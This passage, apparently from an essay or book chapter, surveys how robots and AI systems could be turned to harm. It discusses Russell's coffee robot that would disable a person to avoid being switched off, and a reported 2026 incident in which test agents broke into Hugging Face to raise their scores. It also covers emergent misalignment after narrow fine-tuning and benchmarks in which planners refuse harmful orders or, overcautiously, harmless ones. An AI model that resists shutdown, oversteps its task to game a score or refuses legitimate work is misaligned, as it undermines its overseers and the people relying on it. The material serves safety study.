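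HAL, as the film and the novel portray it, appears to meet the conditions for responsibility. It says, for instance, that it can't rid itself of a suspicion about the mission. Dennett still doesn't conclude that HAL is guilty of murder, because people who qualify as responsible can have excuses. HAL might have suffered something like an emotional breakdown, or its training might have amounted to brainwashing. It might also have acted under duress, since the astronauts planned to disconnect it and it may not have understood that they could reverse this. Dennett argues that a machine could be guilty of murder, and that deciding whether a particular one was would take the same sort of inquiry as for a human defendant.

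An evaluator can predict what a robot will do by adopting the intentional stance, without settling whether it has a mind, but a court would need to establish much more to blame the robot. A robot may be dangerous even if it has no real intentions and fails every test for blame. David Stork, who edited the book in which the HAL essay appeared, expects that for quite some time the guilty mind that matters most will belong to a power-hungry human who uses AI.

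### Sparrow on responsibility

There might also be no human who is clearly to blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft did not malfunction, and its orders contained no mistake. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human pilot had done this, it would be a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we should try for it.

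The programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, it may make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer ordered the aircraft into action, but the order didn't determine whom it would attack. Holding the machine responsible makes sense only if we could punish it, and Sparrow argues that punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to sympathy, or to remorse if we had punished the wrong machine. By contrast, a machine without feelings could satisfy Dennett's version of a guilty mind.

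Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that killing people without meeting this condition treats them like vermin. He concludes that sending autonomous machines to war would be unethical. He compares them most closely to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but can't fully understand what they are doing. He expects machines to remain in this middle ground for the foreseeable future. Keeping a human in charge of each decision to fire would avoid the problem for a while, but he thinks the speed of combat will push armies to drop the requirement.

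One strong reply compares the officer to someone who orders long-range artillery fire. Shells sometimes land off target, and the officer who accepted that risk is responsible when they do. Sparrow concedes that the comparison fits the autonomous weapons of his time. He denies that it will fit later ones, because a weapon that really chooses its own targets is not just inaccurate, and the officer would be responsible for choices he didn't make.

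But an officer can be at fault for handing choices to something that nobody controls, even if he doesn't control each choice. Sparrow's own comparison to child soldiers supports this. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight, and the children's independence was no defence. But being guilty of using the children is different from being guilty of each killing they committed. The officer can therefore be blamed for taking the risk, provided he could have known roughly how large it was. This doesn't fully meet Sparrow's demand that someone be responsible for each death.

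His argument is weaker for a robot in a kitchen, because its main premise comes from the ethics of war. Brakes can fail without anyone being negligent, and few people conclude from this that driving is wrong. Uncertain responsibility would still affect $R$, the cost of making a robot kill, which includes the risk of being caught. A murderer who could plausibly say that the robot had made its own choice would face less of that risk.

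### Harm that no person intends

A robot might also attack someone even though neither its maker nor its user meant any harm and no intruder was involved. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any system that pursues goals will tend to behave in certain ways unless its designers take precautions. Eshelman and Derrick list four of these drives: to use resources efficiently, to avoid losing them, to acquire more, and to look for new ways of reaching the goal. Omohundro expected such a system to resist being turned off and to gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have to program in these tendencies, because they would follow from pursuing a goal effectively. The general idea, called instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different final goals have reason to adopt many of the same means.

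The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot that someone sends to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. In a public exchange on Facebook in 2019, Russell put this as a small decision problem. The robot's only reward is for the coffee, a person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would disable the person. Let $q$ be the probability that the person would switch it off before it finished, $v$ the value that its goal gives to the coffee, and $c$ the amount that its goal counts against disabling someone. If the robot is otherwise sure to succeed, leaving the person alone is worth $(1-q)v$ and disabling the person is worth $v-c$. Disabling scores higher when

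$$v - c > (1-q)v, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad qv > c.$$

If the goal includes only coffee, $c$ is zero, and any chance of being switched off is enough. The calculation has no term for hatred, ambition or fear of death.

Greater ability increases the danger here even though everyone involved means well, as with the home robot that wrestled an innocent husband to the ground. But the result assumes a robot that compares plans by expected reward. An action model that imitates demonstrations doesn't do this, and the people it imitates presumably didn't knock anyone down to reach the coffee machine.

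The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun are among the best-known critics of such worries. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argues that being intelligent is not the same as wanting something. He says people want to dominate one another because natural selection shaped them in competition, and engineers have no reason to build that desire into a machine. LeCun makes a similar argument. Even if they are entirely right, this doesn't affect Russell's calculation, which doesn't assume that the robot wants to dominate. The calculation also doesn't show that machines will be ambitious. As LeCun pointed out in the same exchange, the robot has no more reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee.

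Their other objections do address the argument. LeCun said that engineers would have to be extraordinarily foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, and that they could add more terms as problems appeared. In the inequality above, he expects them to make $c$ large. Pinker adds that weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so a machine that caused havoc by following one instruction literally wouldn't be intelligent. But a machine could understand what its owner would have wanted and still not have that as its goal. LeCun's objection is stronger, and it makes the dispute one about engineering. A coffee robot needs a large enough $c$ for every harmful shortcut its planner might find, including those its designers never thought of, and people disagree about how reliably designers can provide that.

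An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence, although it involved software agents and not robots. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. The break-in was a means to a better score, so the case is closer to Russell's coffee robot than to a machine that wants power. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

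## Measure how small a change turns help into harm

The argument from general intelligence assumes that changing a robot's goal is easy. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. They built a robot that helped a player win a game, then changed one line of its code, and it made the player lose. In the peer-reviewed version (2018), they report the same experiments but take a gloomier view of them, as Winfield had by then come to doubt that robots should have ethics of their own.

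### The shell game

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups, shuffles them and takes bets on where it is. Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a player with a robot assistant called Walter, which can see through the cups. Their laboratory version used two Nao robots, humanoids 60 cm tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. A red one stood in for the human player and a blue one was the assistant. Two marked spots on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one wrong, which a robot pressed by walking onto them. The assistant received the answer at the start of each trial, while the player set off towards one of the buttons without being given the answer.

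About once a second, the assistant's ethical layer went through three operations:

1. It generated five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point at the left button, or point at the right button.
2. It predicted how each action would end. It inferred the player's destination from the direction of walking and extended both robots' paths at their current speeds. If the paths came within half a metre of each other, it predicted that both robots would stop there, since both ran software for avoiding obstacles. It also assumed that the player would go wherever the assistant pointed.
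3. It evaluated each predicted ending with a score and enforced the action with the highest one, provided that the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 0.2.

The score depends on $d$, the distance in metres between a robot's predicted final position and the wrong button:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}.$$

The layer computes this once for the player and once for the assistant, and one line of code then combines the two results into a total. Vanderelst and Winfield wrote three versions of that line and left the rest of the program unchanged.

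| Version | Total score | Player heads for the correct button | Player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | $q_{\text{player}}$ | Assistant does nothing; player wins | Assistant points at the correct button; player switches and wins |
| Competitive | $q_{\text{assistant}}$ | Assistant walks to the correct button and blocks the player | Assistant walks to the correct button; player loses |
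| Aggressive | $-q_{\text{player}}$ | Assistant points at the wrong button; player switches and loses | Assistant does nothing; player loses |

A player standing on the wrong button has $d = 0$ and a score of $1/(1 + e^{2.5}) \approx 0.076$. If the correct button is, say, a metre away, a player standing there scores $1/(1 + e^{-7.5}) \approx 0.999$. If the player is walking to the wrong button, doing nothing leads to a score of 0.076 and pointing at the correct button leads to 0.999, so the ethical assistant points.

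With the minus sign, the same two endings score $-0.076$ and $-0.999$. The first is now higher, so the aggressive assistant stands still and lets the player lose. If the player is walking to the correct button, the assistant points at the wrong one, because doing so raises the total from $-0.999$ to $-0.076$.

The rule about a difference of 0.2 gives no protection here, because the gap between the two endings is about 0.92 in the ethical version and stays the same when the sign is reversed. A rule that the best action must score above 0.5 would have kept the aggressive assistant from acting, because all its scores are negative. That rule would catch an accidental reversal, but someone who reversed the sign on purpose could probably change the rule too.

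The competitive version can do harm without a minus sign. Its total leaves out the player, like the goal of Russell's coffee robot, and the player loses whenever the assistant gets in the way.

### How much the experiment proves

The harm in the experiment was a lost game. A Nao is too small to threaten a healthy adult, and changing a line of code didn't make it any stronger. The edit only changed the order of preference among five existing actions, so the aggressive assistant could do nothing worse than the worst of those five. If a robot chooses among a known set of actions by a score, an evaluator can therefore reverse the score in simulation and see how bad the result is. For Walter, the result is misleading advice, but a robot that can also pour boiling water might scald someone.

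The aggressive assistant also depended on the player obeying it. The prediction module assumed that the player would follow the pointing arm, and the player was a robot programmed to do so. A person who had lost twice on the assistant's advice would probably stop taking it. This kind of deception works best on people who have good reason to trust the robot, and a robot can give them that reason by being helpful.

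The paper shows three runs for each combination of assistant and player, 18 in all. So few runs would be weak evidence of how often something happens, but that matters less here because the result follows from the arithmetic. More runs would mostly have tested how well the robots walked. Vanderelst and Winfield call the outcome "hardly surprising".

A more serious limitation is that the people who changed the line had also written it, so they knew where it was and what it did, and they had full access to the program. The figure of one line leaves out the work of finding the right place to edit, getting permission to write there and checking that the robot still functions. The experiment puts one component of $R$, the total effort of making an existing robot kill, close to zero for someone who already has the access and the knowledge.

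The 2018 paper also argues that explicit ethical rules make a robot "uniquely vulnerable", because they concentrate its behaviour in a few places that an attacker can change, and that robots without such rules are much harder to turn into weapons. The experiment didn't test this comparison, since every version of the assistant had an ethical layer. The weakness may also come from the compact score rather than from ethics. A delivery robot that chose its routes by a hand-written formula with no moral content would be similarly vulnerable to a change in one line.

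Winfield's blog post about the experiment, *The Dark side of Ethical Robots* (2016), points out that almost all of the code stayed the same, including the part that predicts consequences. Commenters objected that the single line was a design choice. One proposed a separate processor that would detect nearby people, predict the effect of each motor command and cut the power if the command would hurt someone. It would work independently of the software that picks the robot's aims, so editing the evaluation line would not affect it.

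Another reader suggested rating plans for ethics and effectiveness together, so that reversing the result would select a bad aim and a poor way of achieving it. Whether this works depends on how the designer combines the ratings. For example, a plan might get $+1$ for a good aim or $-1$ for a bad one, and 1 if it would achieve its aim or 0 if it wouldn't. If the robot adds the two numbers, the effective good plan scores 2 and the ineffective bad plan scores $-1$. Reversing the total makes the ineffective bad plan win, which harms nobody. If the robot multiplies them, the effective bad plan scores $-1$ and wins when the sign is reversed. Neither design helps if only the aim's rating changes sign.

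### A reversed sign in a learned system

Vanderelst and Winfield wrote Walter's score by hand. A neural network contains no line like "help the player", but developers often train such networks with a score, and somebody writes the code that applies that score.

Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe what happened when a team at OpenAI got a sign wrong. The team was training a language model to continue passages from books in a cheerful way. People read four continuations at a time and picked the most positive and happy one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the language model then learned by trial and error to write what the reward model scored highly. To keep the text natural, the training also penalised the model for drifting away from its original way of writing. In symbols, the team wanted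 a new model $\pi$ that maximised

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\rho$ the original model, $\mathrm{KL}$ a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The best possible solution gives a continuation $y$ of a passage $x$ the probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

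So the new model writes what the original model might have written, with a strong tilt towards whatever people liked.

Then a bug introduced while reorganising the code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model was trained to produce negative text that was still natural language. In the formula above, this corresponds to replacing $e^{r/\beta}$ with $e^{-r/\beta}$. Suppose the original model finds two continuations equally likely, their rewards are $+1$ and $-1$, and $\beta = 1$. The intended training would make the first about 7.4 times as likely as the second ($e^2 \approx 7.4$), while the faulty training would make the second about 7.4 times as likely as the first. The factor $\rho$, which represents what the model had learned about English, is the same in both cases.

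The instructions had told the human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon produced nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed only when it had finished, and the raters had no authority to stop it. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a mechanism like the cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the line, could have prevented this by letting any rater halt the training.

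The case resembles Walter's, since one error turned good behaviour into its opposite and left the skill intact. But Walter uses its score every second, so a change takes effect at once. The language model used its reward only during training, so reversing the sign afterwards would have had no effect. Redirecting a finished action model in the same way means training it again. A robot that still uses a learned score while it works is closer to Walter.

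### Narrow training that spreads

The sign error gave the model a bad objective for the same task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one task badly can also change how it behaves in others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, they used 6,000 artificial programming tasks with answers that contained security holes. The original model hardly ever wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned one did more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. On one set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful, compared with 0% before.

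Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* reports a rate of 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and quotes Betley's explanation that more powerful models are better at generalising. If he is right, his explanation supports a form of the argument from intelligence, because the ability that makes a model useful in new situations would also make it repeat a bad habit there.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

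*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from OpenAI, found the effect well beyond programming. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with about 6,000 questions in each. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly worse, while the matching sets of good advice didn't. After training on incorrect car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurdly wrong advice, so a developer who skimmed the training data might miss the more harmful set.

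Wang and colleagues also tested the closest equivalent of Walter's changed line in a trained model. They used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model, either with an automatic grader that rewarded accurate answers or with one that rewarded inaccurate answers. Rewarding inaccurate answers made the model broadly misaligned in many of the fields they tried. A grader gives very little information, only one number per answer, so they infer that general bad behaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

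They then looked for that representation inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity down into features, each a direction in that activity. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The most effective corresponded to a toxic character. Adding it to the original model's activity produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report similar control in four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Amplifying single features produced harmful answers at rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

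This is the best evidence that a learned system can have something like Walter's line, but the resemblance is imperfect. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that subtracting a direction strongly suppressed the unwanted behaviour, while adding it to normal models did little. The study measured how often programming code appeared in answers to unrelated questions, which isn't the same as harm. Still, the result suggests that a direction that suppresses a behaviour when subtracted won't always produce it when added.

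### How reliable the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models. They trained each on insecure code and, to control for the effect of further training in general, separately on secure code. Only two models, both very large at 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned both times when the researchers repeated the training with a different random starting point. Three others became misaligned in only one of two attempts.

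They also found that misalignment set in late. By the last safe checkpoint, the affected models had learned 93% of the programming task on average, so a developer could often stop training early and keep most of the benefit. Stopping early protects well against accidents, but a person who wanted a misaligned model would keep training.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 training datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. The models' average shifts ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. The researchers found no clear link between a model's size and its shift, but all their models were smaller than the two in which Schreiber and Goldstein saw a consistent effect, so the studies don't contradict each other. Domingues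 and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset. They think the lowest value may reflect an unusual architecture that their training method barely reached.

Models trained on insecure code, the original trigger, averaged 0.00 on Betley's eight questions in this study, but their answers became more discriminatory, by 0.18 on the scale. An evaluator who asked only the well-known questions would have passed these models.

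Researchers also disagree about how easily developers can undo the damage. Wang and colleagues restored GPT-4o with about 200 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw a smaller model recover after only 40. But their good answers were longer than their bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once they made the lengths similar, so part of the apparent change in character may have been a change in style.

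Rao and colleagues also gave their misaligned model a standard set of harmful requests and found no strong sign that it had become more willing to comply. The model mainly gave bad answers to innocent questions. Someone who wants a robot to kill a particular person needs it to follow a harmful order, and narrow training on bad code or bad advice may not make it do so.

### Building an ability and redirecting it

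In all of these experiments, redirecting a system's abilities took a tiny fraction of the work needed to build them. Vanderelst and Winfield had to design a system that tracked two walking robots and predicted their movements, but they redirected it by changing one line of code. Ziegler and colleagues found that about 5,000 human judgements were enough to give a language model a new preference, and the sign error that reversed one took no judgements. Schreiber and Goldstein used 5,400 examples and 43 training steps, even for the model with 671 billion parameters. By comparison, the action model OpenVLA learned from about a million demonstrations.

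These quantities are in different units, so they don't give an exact ratio. The large difference between them matters because different people bear them. The maker bears $B$ for legitimate reasons and spreads it over thousands of customers. Anyone who later misuses the robot bears only $D$ and benefits from an investment he could never have made himself. The argument from general intelligence is right about this, and the benefit grows as robots become more capable.

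But $D$ stays small only while the new goal can use skills that the robot already has. It is more accurate to write

$$D = D_{\text{goal}} + D_{\text{skill}}.$$

For Walter, $D_{\text{skill}}$ was zero, because misleading a player takes the same pointing as helping one. The language models could already write about violence because they had read a great deal of it. A robot that has learned from demonstrations of housework has probably never seen anyone overpower a struggling adult. Teaching it to do that would take new demonstrations and much practice, so its developers would have to redo a large part of the work of building it. For a victim who can't move or resist, $D_{\text{skill}}$ could be close to zero.

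$D$ also leaves out who has access to the model. Anyone can retrain an open model such as OpenVLA, while a company that keeps its action model on its own servers can control who trains it and on what data. The computing power to retrain a very large model is also expensive, though the models that run on a robot's own computer are usually much smaller.

None of these experiments retrained an action model. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) is closer to robotics because it covers agents that process images as well as text. A robot that plans with a language model could plausibly have the same problem, because its manufacturer may fine-tune the model for a particular hospital or warehouse. It is still an open question whether fine-tuning that leads to bad advice in text would also lead to harmful movement.

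For a robot's owner, accidental misalignment may be the more pressing risk. A robot that turned harmful in 6% of its tasks would be an unreliable murder weapon, but no hospital could accept it as a nurse's assistant. Anyone who fine-tunes a planner should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards, including tests of tasks unrelated to the new training. Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison is a good model, in which a second copy is trained on harmless examples of the same kind to see whether the two copies behave differently.

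## Test what the robot does with a harmful order

If a robot takes orders in ordinary language, someone who wants to misuse it can just tell it to do something harmful, without editing its code, as the experimenters did with Walter, or retraining it. This takes almost no effort unless the robot refuses. In 2026, several research groups tested how often robots' software refuses such orders. Some language-model planners refused most of them, while others refused hardly any. Action models, which output only movements, showed almost no sign of refusing until researchers retrained them.

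### Planners in a simulated hospital

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 270 harmful orders to 72 language models, each acting as the planner of a simulated hospital robot. The orders were split evenly among nine categories, including delaying an emergency response, tampering with medical devices, physical abuse, wrong treatment and theft of supplies. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote most of the orders. It kept declining to write them for three categories, so a smaller version of the same model wrote those.

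Each planner received a description of a room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment, and a list of the robot's 11 skills, such as picking up an object. It then received one order and could either issue commands or refuse. The simulation reported every valid command as carried out, so a planner couldn't look safe just because the robot had failed to execute a harmful command. A newer model, GPT-5.4, judged the responses against the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The violation rate is the share of a planner's responses that broke at least one principle.

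The mean violation rate was 54.4%, and individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models. Among the large families, Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest mean (13.5%) and Meta's Llama models had the highest (80.7%).

If a user gives the order plainly and only once, the violation rate is a rough estimate of $P(G \mid A)$, the probability that the robot takes on the harmful goal once someone has it. A rate near the top of the range is a better estimate if the user can choose the robot.

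In most model families, orders to delay an emergency response or change a medical device's settings led to more violations than orders to steal or smash things. Nakao and Takemoto suspect that such orders are harder to refuse because they resemble legitimate requests from hospital staff. They are also among the orders that could most easily kill, because changing the settings of a life-support machine takes little strength.

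A planner that refused every order would have a violation rate of zero but be useless. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite each harmful order as a harmless one of similar length and structure. On average the models refused 11.9% of the harmless orders, and across all 72 models, refusing harmless orders did not correlate significantly with having a low violation rate. But within the Claude family, models with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless orders. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them. Nurses would probably stop using a robot that refused a third of their reasonable requests, and some of those refusals could harm a patient.

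Adding a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 worst models only lowered their mean violation rate from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, one medical model refused 96.3% of harmless orders, up from 7.0%. Specialising a model in medicine didn't reliably reduce violations either. The medical model had fewer violations than its general-purpose counterpart in only seven of 14 comparisons, so a hospital shouldn't treat a medical label as evidence of safety.

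### Larger and newer planners

Among the open-weight models, the larger and newer ones violated less. Nakao and Takemoto fitted a linear model to 45 of them, which predicts the violation rate $\hat{v}$ as

$$\hat{v} = 0.692 - 0.105\,z_{\text{size}} - 0.130\,z_{\text{date}}.$$

Here $z_{\text{size}}$ and $z_{\text{date}}$ are the number of standard deviations by which a model exceeds the average in size (on a logarithmic scale) and release date. The prediction is about 69% for an average model and $0.692 - 0.105 - 0.130 = 0.457$, or about 46%, for a model one standard deviation above average in both.

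This is evidence against the claim that a more intelligent robot is easier to turn to harm, at least by giving it an order. A planner that understands more about hospitals should also be better at predicting how an order would affect a patient. But size is only a rough measure of intelligence, and developers have put more effort into teaching newer models to refuse. The study can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of better understanding. Llama models had high violation rates even at 70 billion parameters, so size alone isn't enough to prevent violations.

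The distinction matters because someone with access to a model's parameters can train it further. Nakao and Takemoto cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety training. If a large model refuses mainly because its developer taught it to, it may stop refusing after someone retrains it, however intelligent it is.

Many hospitals would have to run an open-weight model on their own machines, because privacy rules often make it hard to send patients' data to an outside company. These models had far higher violation rates in the study, and the smaller ones, which need the least hardware, tended to do worst.

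### Asking for a location instead of an answer

A planner usually has to produce something that other software can use, such as a command or the coordinates of an object. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still refuse harmful requests when they have to respond with a location in an image instead of words. They gave five models 15,401 harmful requests about images in two forms, keeping the image and the harmful intent the same. The models had to answer in words in one form, and mark the relevant person, object or area with a point or a box in the other.

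All five models refused less often when asked to mark a location than when asked a question. The average gap ranged from 31 to 59 percentage points across the sets of requests. The set closest to robotics contains 164 requests that the researchers derived from robot-safety rules. In that set, the models refused 43.8% of the questions but only 12.7% of the requests to mark something. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious of the five, dropped from 86.0% to 39.6%. The real gap may be larger, because the judge also counted empty answers and boxes around clearly irrelevant objects as refusals, and some of those were probably mistakes rather than refusals.

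Shayegani and colleagues think this happens because developers train models to refuse in text but include no examples of refusal when training them to locate objects. A model can produce a good argument against an action and still output the action. VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before it answers. On requests that called for a stereotype about the people in a picture, its reasoning supported refusal 64.5% of the time, yet it marked a target in more than 99% of cases.

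An evaluator who only talks to a robot's planner could therefore badly overestimate how often the robot will refuse harmful orders at work. Nakao and Takemoto similarly warn that requiring a planner to reply in machine-readable commands may alone make it less likely to refuse.

### Action models and the reason for a task

An action model can refuse an order only through its movements, for example by staying still or backing away, and ordinary training on demonstrations doesn't teach it when to do that. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested whether the stated purpose of a task changes what such a model does. They used five tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as turning on a stove or putting cream cheese in a bowl, and added a reason to each instruction. In some runs the reason was harmless, such as preparing dinner. In others it was to hurt a person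 or a pet, stated at three levels of explicitness. The act, the objects and the scene stayed the same, much as in the kettle example.

A model named $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the task in 97.1% of the runs with a harmless reason. With a harmful reason, it completed the task in 95.4%, 96.6% and 95.4% of the runs at the three degrees of openness. Each group had 175 runs, so these results differ from the harmless group by only one to three runs, and the purpose had no visible effect. Human readers, however, recognised an intention to harm in 82% to 100% of the harmful instructions they checked, depending on the degree of openness.

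The other model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 19 of 20 runs when the instruction contained only the task. It completed none of the 560 runs in which the researchers added a reason, including the 140 in which the reason was harmless. If Karne and Balaji had tested only harmful instructions, the model would have appeared perfectly safe. It could handle short additions and many paraphrases, but its training had paired each task with one fixed instruction, and it failed when a whole sentence was added.

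Unlike a robot that refuses, a robot that fails would have failed at a harmless order of the same kind too. Evaluators can estimate the difference by comparing success rates. Let $h$ be the success rate on harmful orders and $b$ the rate on matching harmless ones. If both need the same skill, the share of harmful orders that the robot refused is about

$$r = 1 - \frac{h}{b}.$$

For $\pi_{0.5}$, the lowest of the harmful rates gives $r = 1 - 0.954/0.971 \approx 0.02$, which is small enough to be chance. For OpenVLA-OFT, both rates are zero, so $r$ is undefined, as it should be, because the test doesn't show whether that model would refuse anything.

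A similar problem arises with language models that operate software tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a response as a refusal only if the model declines because the action is harmful or forbidden, and records "I can't do that" separately. One response can contain both. A model can also say it is unable to carry out an action and then describe how to do it, in which case it has failed without refusing. The distinction matters to a robot's owner because a failure protects people only until a software update fixes it.

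Karne and Balaji also tested whether the models' internal activity distinguishes harmful instructions from harmless ones, using a simple classifier called a linear probe. They scored the probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both action models were built from vision-language models, which take images as well as text and were themselves built from language models. The probes scored almost 1 on these earlier models. Compared with their vision-language predecessors, the score was 0.14 to 0.27 lower for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.03 to 0.20 lower for $\pi_{0.5}$. Learning to control a robot apparently weakened the internal distinction between harmful and harmless instructions.

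The action models might still contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. A classifier given only the words in each instruction scored between 0.97 and 1, so the probes may have been detecting vocabulary more than purpose. That doesn't explain the drop, though, because every model received the same instructions. Both action models had also received extra training on this set of simulated tasks, which may have caused some of the loss. In any case, $\pi_{0.5}$ still had some trace of the purpose and did the task anyway.

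Monitors outside the robot, which are supposed to catch what the action model doesn't, also missed many of the harmful requests.

### Harmful twins of ordinary tasks

A robot can't see its owner's purpose but can see a knife and a baby, so it may be fairer to test whether an action model responds to dangerous objects. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of simulated tasks that need nearly the same movements but involve different objects. For example, handing a toy to a baby is harmless, but handing over a knife is not. They fine-tuned four action models on 1,000 demonstrations of harmless tasks only, then tested them on ten pairs.

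They recorded how far each run progressed in order to separate refusing from failing. A run counted as an attempt once the robot's hand came within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, as committed once the hand or the object reached a position from which the outcome was imminent, and as a success once the task was complete. The table gives averages over the ten pairs.

| Model | Success on harmless task | Success on harmful twin | Committed on harmful twin |
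|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| $\pi_0$ | 36% | 33% | 61% |

Models that were better at harmless tasks were also better at the harmful ones, although their fine-tuning had included no harmful demonstrations. Within each model, both abilities also improved together as training went on. Early in training, $\pi_0$ never succeeded in putting a hazardous object into a drinking glass. By the end, it succeeded in 34% of runs, about as often as in the harmless version of the task.

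The evidence on action models therefore supports the argument from general intelligence. Greater skill carried over to harmful tasks with almost no resistance, whereas larger and newer planners resisted more than smaller and older ones. A robot that combines an advanced planner with an advanced action model could be better both at recognising a harmful order and at carrying out any order its planner accepts.

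Success rates can be misleading because they leave out runs in which a robot reaches the middle stage, committing to the harmful action, but fails to complete it. In a task with a power socket, NORA completed the harmful version slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% of runs against 36%) but committed to it more often (62% against 46%). Its lower success rate reflected clumsiness at the end rather than greater caution.

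Chen and colleagues repeated the test with $\pi_0$ on a real robot arm, using five groups of tasks and 100 trials of each instruction. They replaced the baby with a soft mannequin, disconnected the power strip and left the cigarette unlit. The arm completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the harmful ones, so $r$ is about 0.14. In the group with the mannequin, the rates were 89% and 82%. The result was therefore not limited to the simulator.

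### Teaching refusal and what it costs

Teaching action models to hold back from hazards they can see turned out to be fairly easy. Chen and colleagues generated demonstrations in which the arm starts a harmful task, approaches the objects, and then returns to its resting position before committing to the action. They mixed these in equal numbers with the harmless demonstrations. After this training, the real arm completed only 0.4% of the harmful tasks and 47.4% of the harmless ones, the latter slightly higher than before. That puts $r$ at about 0.99.

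In simulation, the harmful success rate of $\pi_0$ fell from 33% to 4% and its commitment rate from 61% to 6%. The drop in commitment is more convincing, because it means the arm was stopping early and not just failing at the last step. Most of the remaining failures involved pairs that look alike, such as handing things to a baby. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had partly learned to react to surface features. The real arm completed no harmful orders in 100 trials with the mannequin, but a robot with a true rate of 3% would get the same result about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$).

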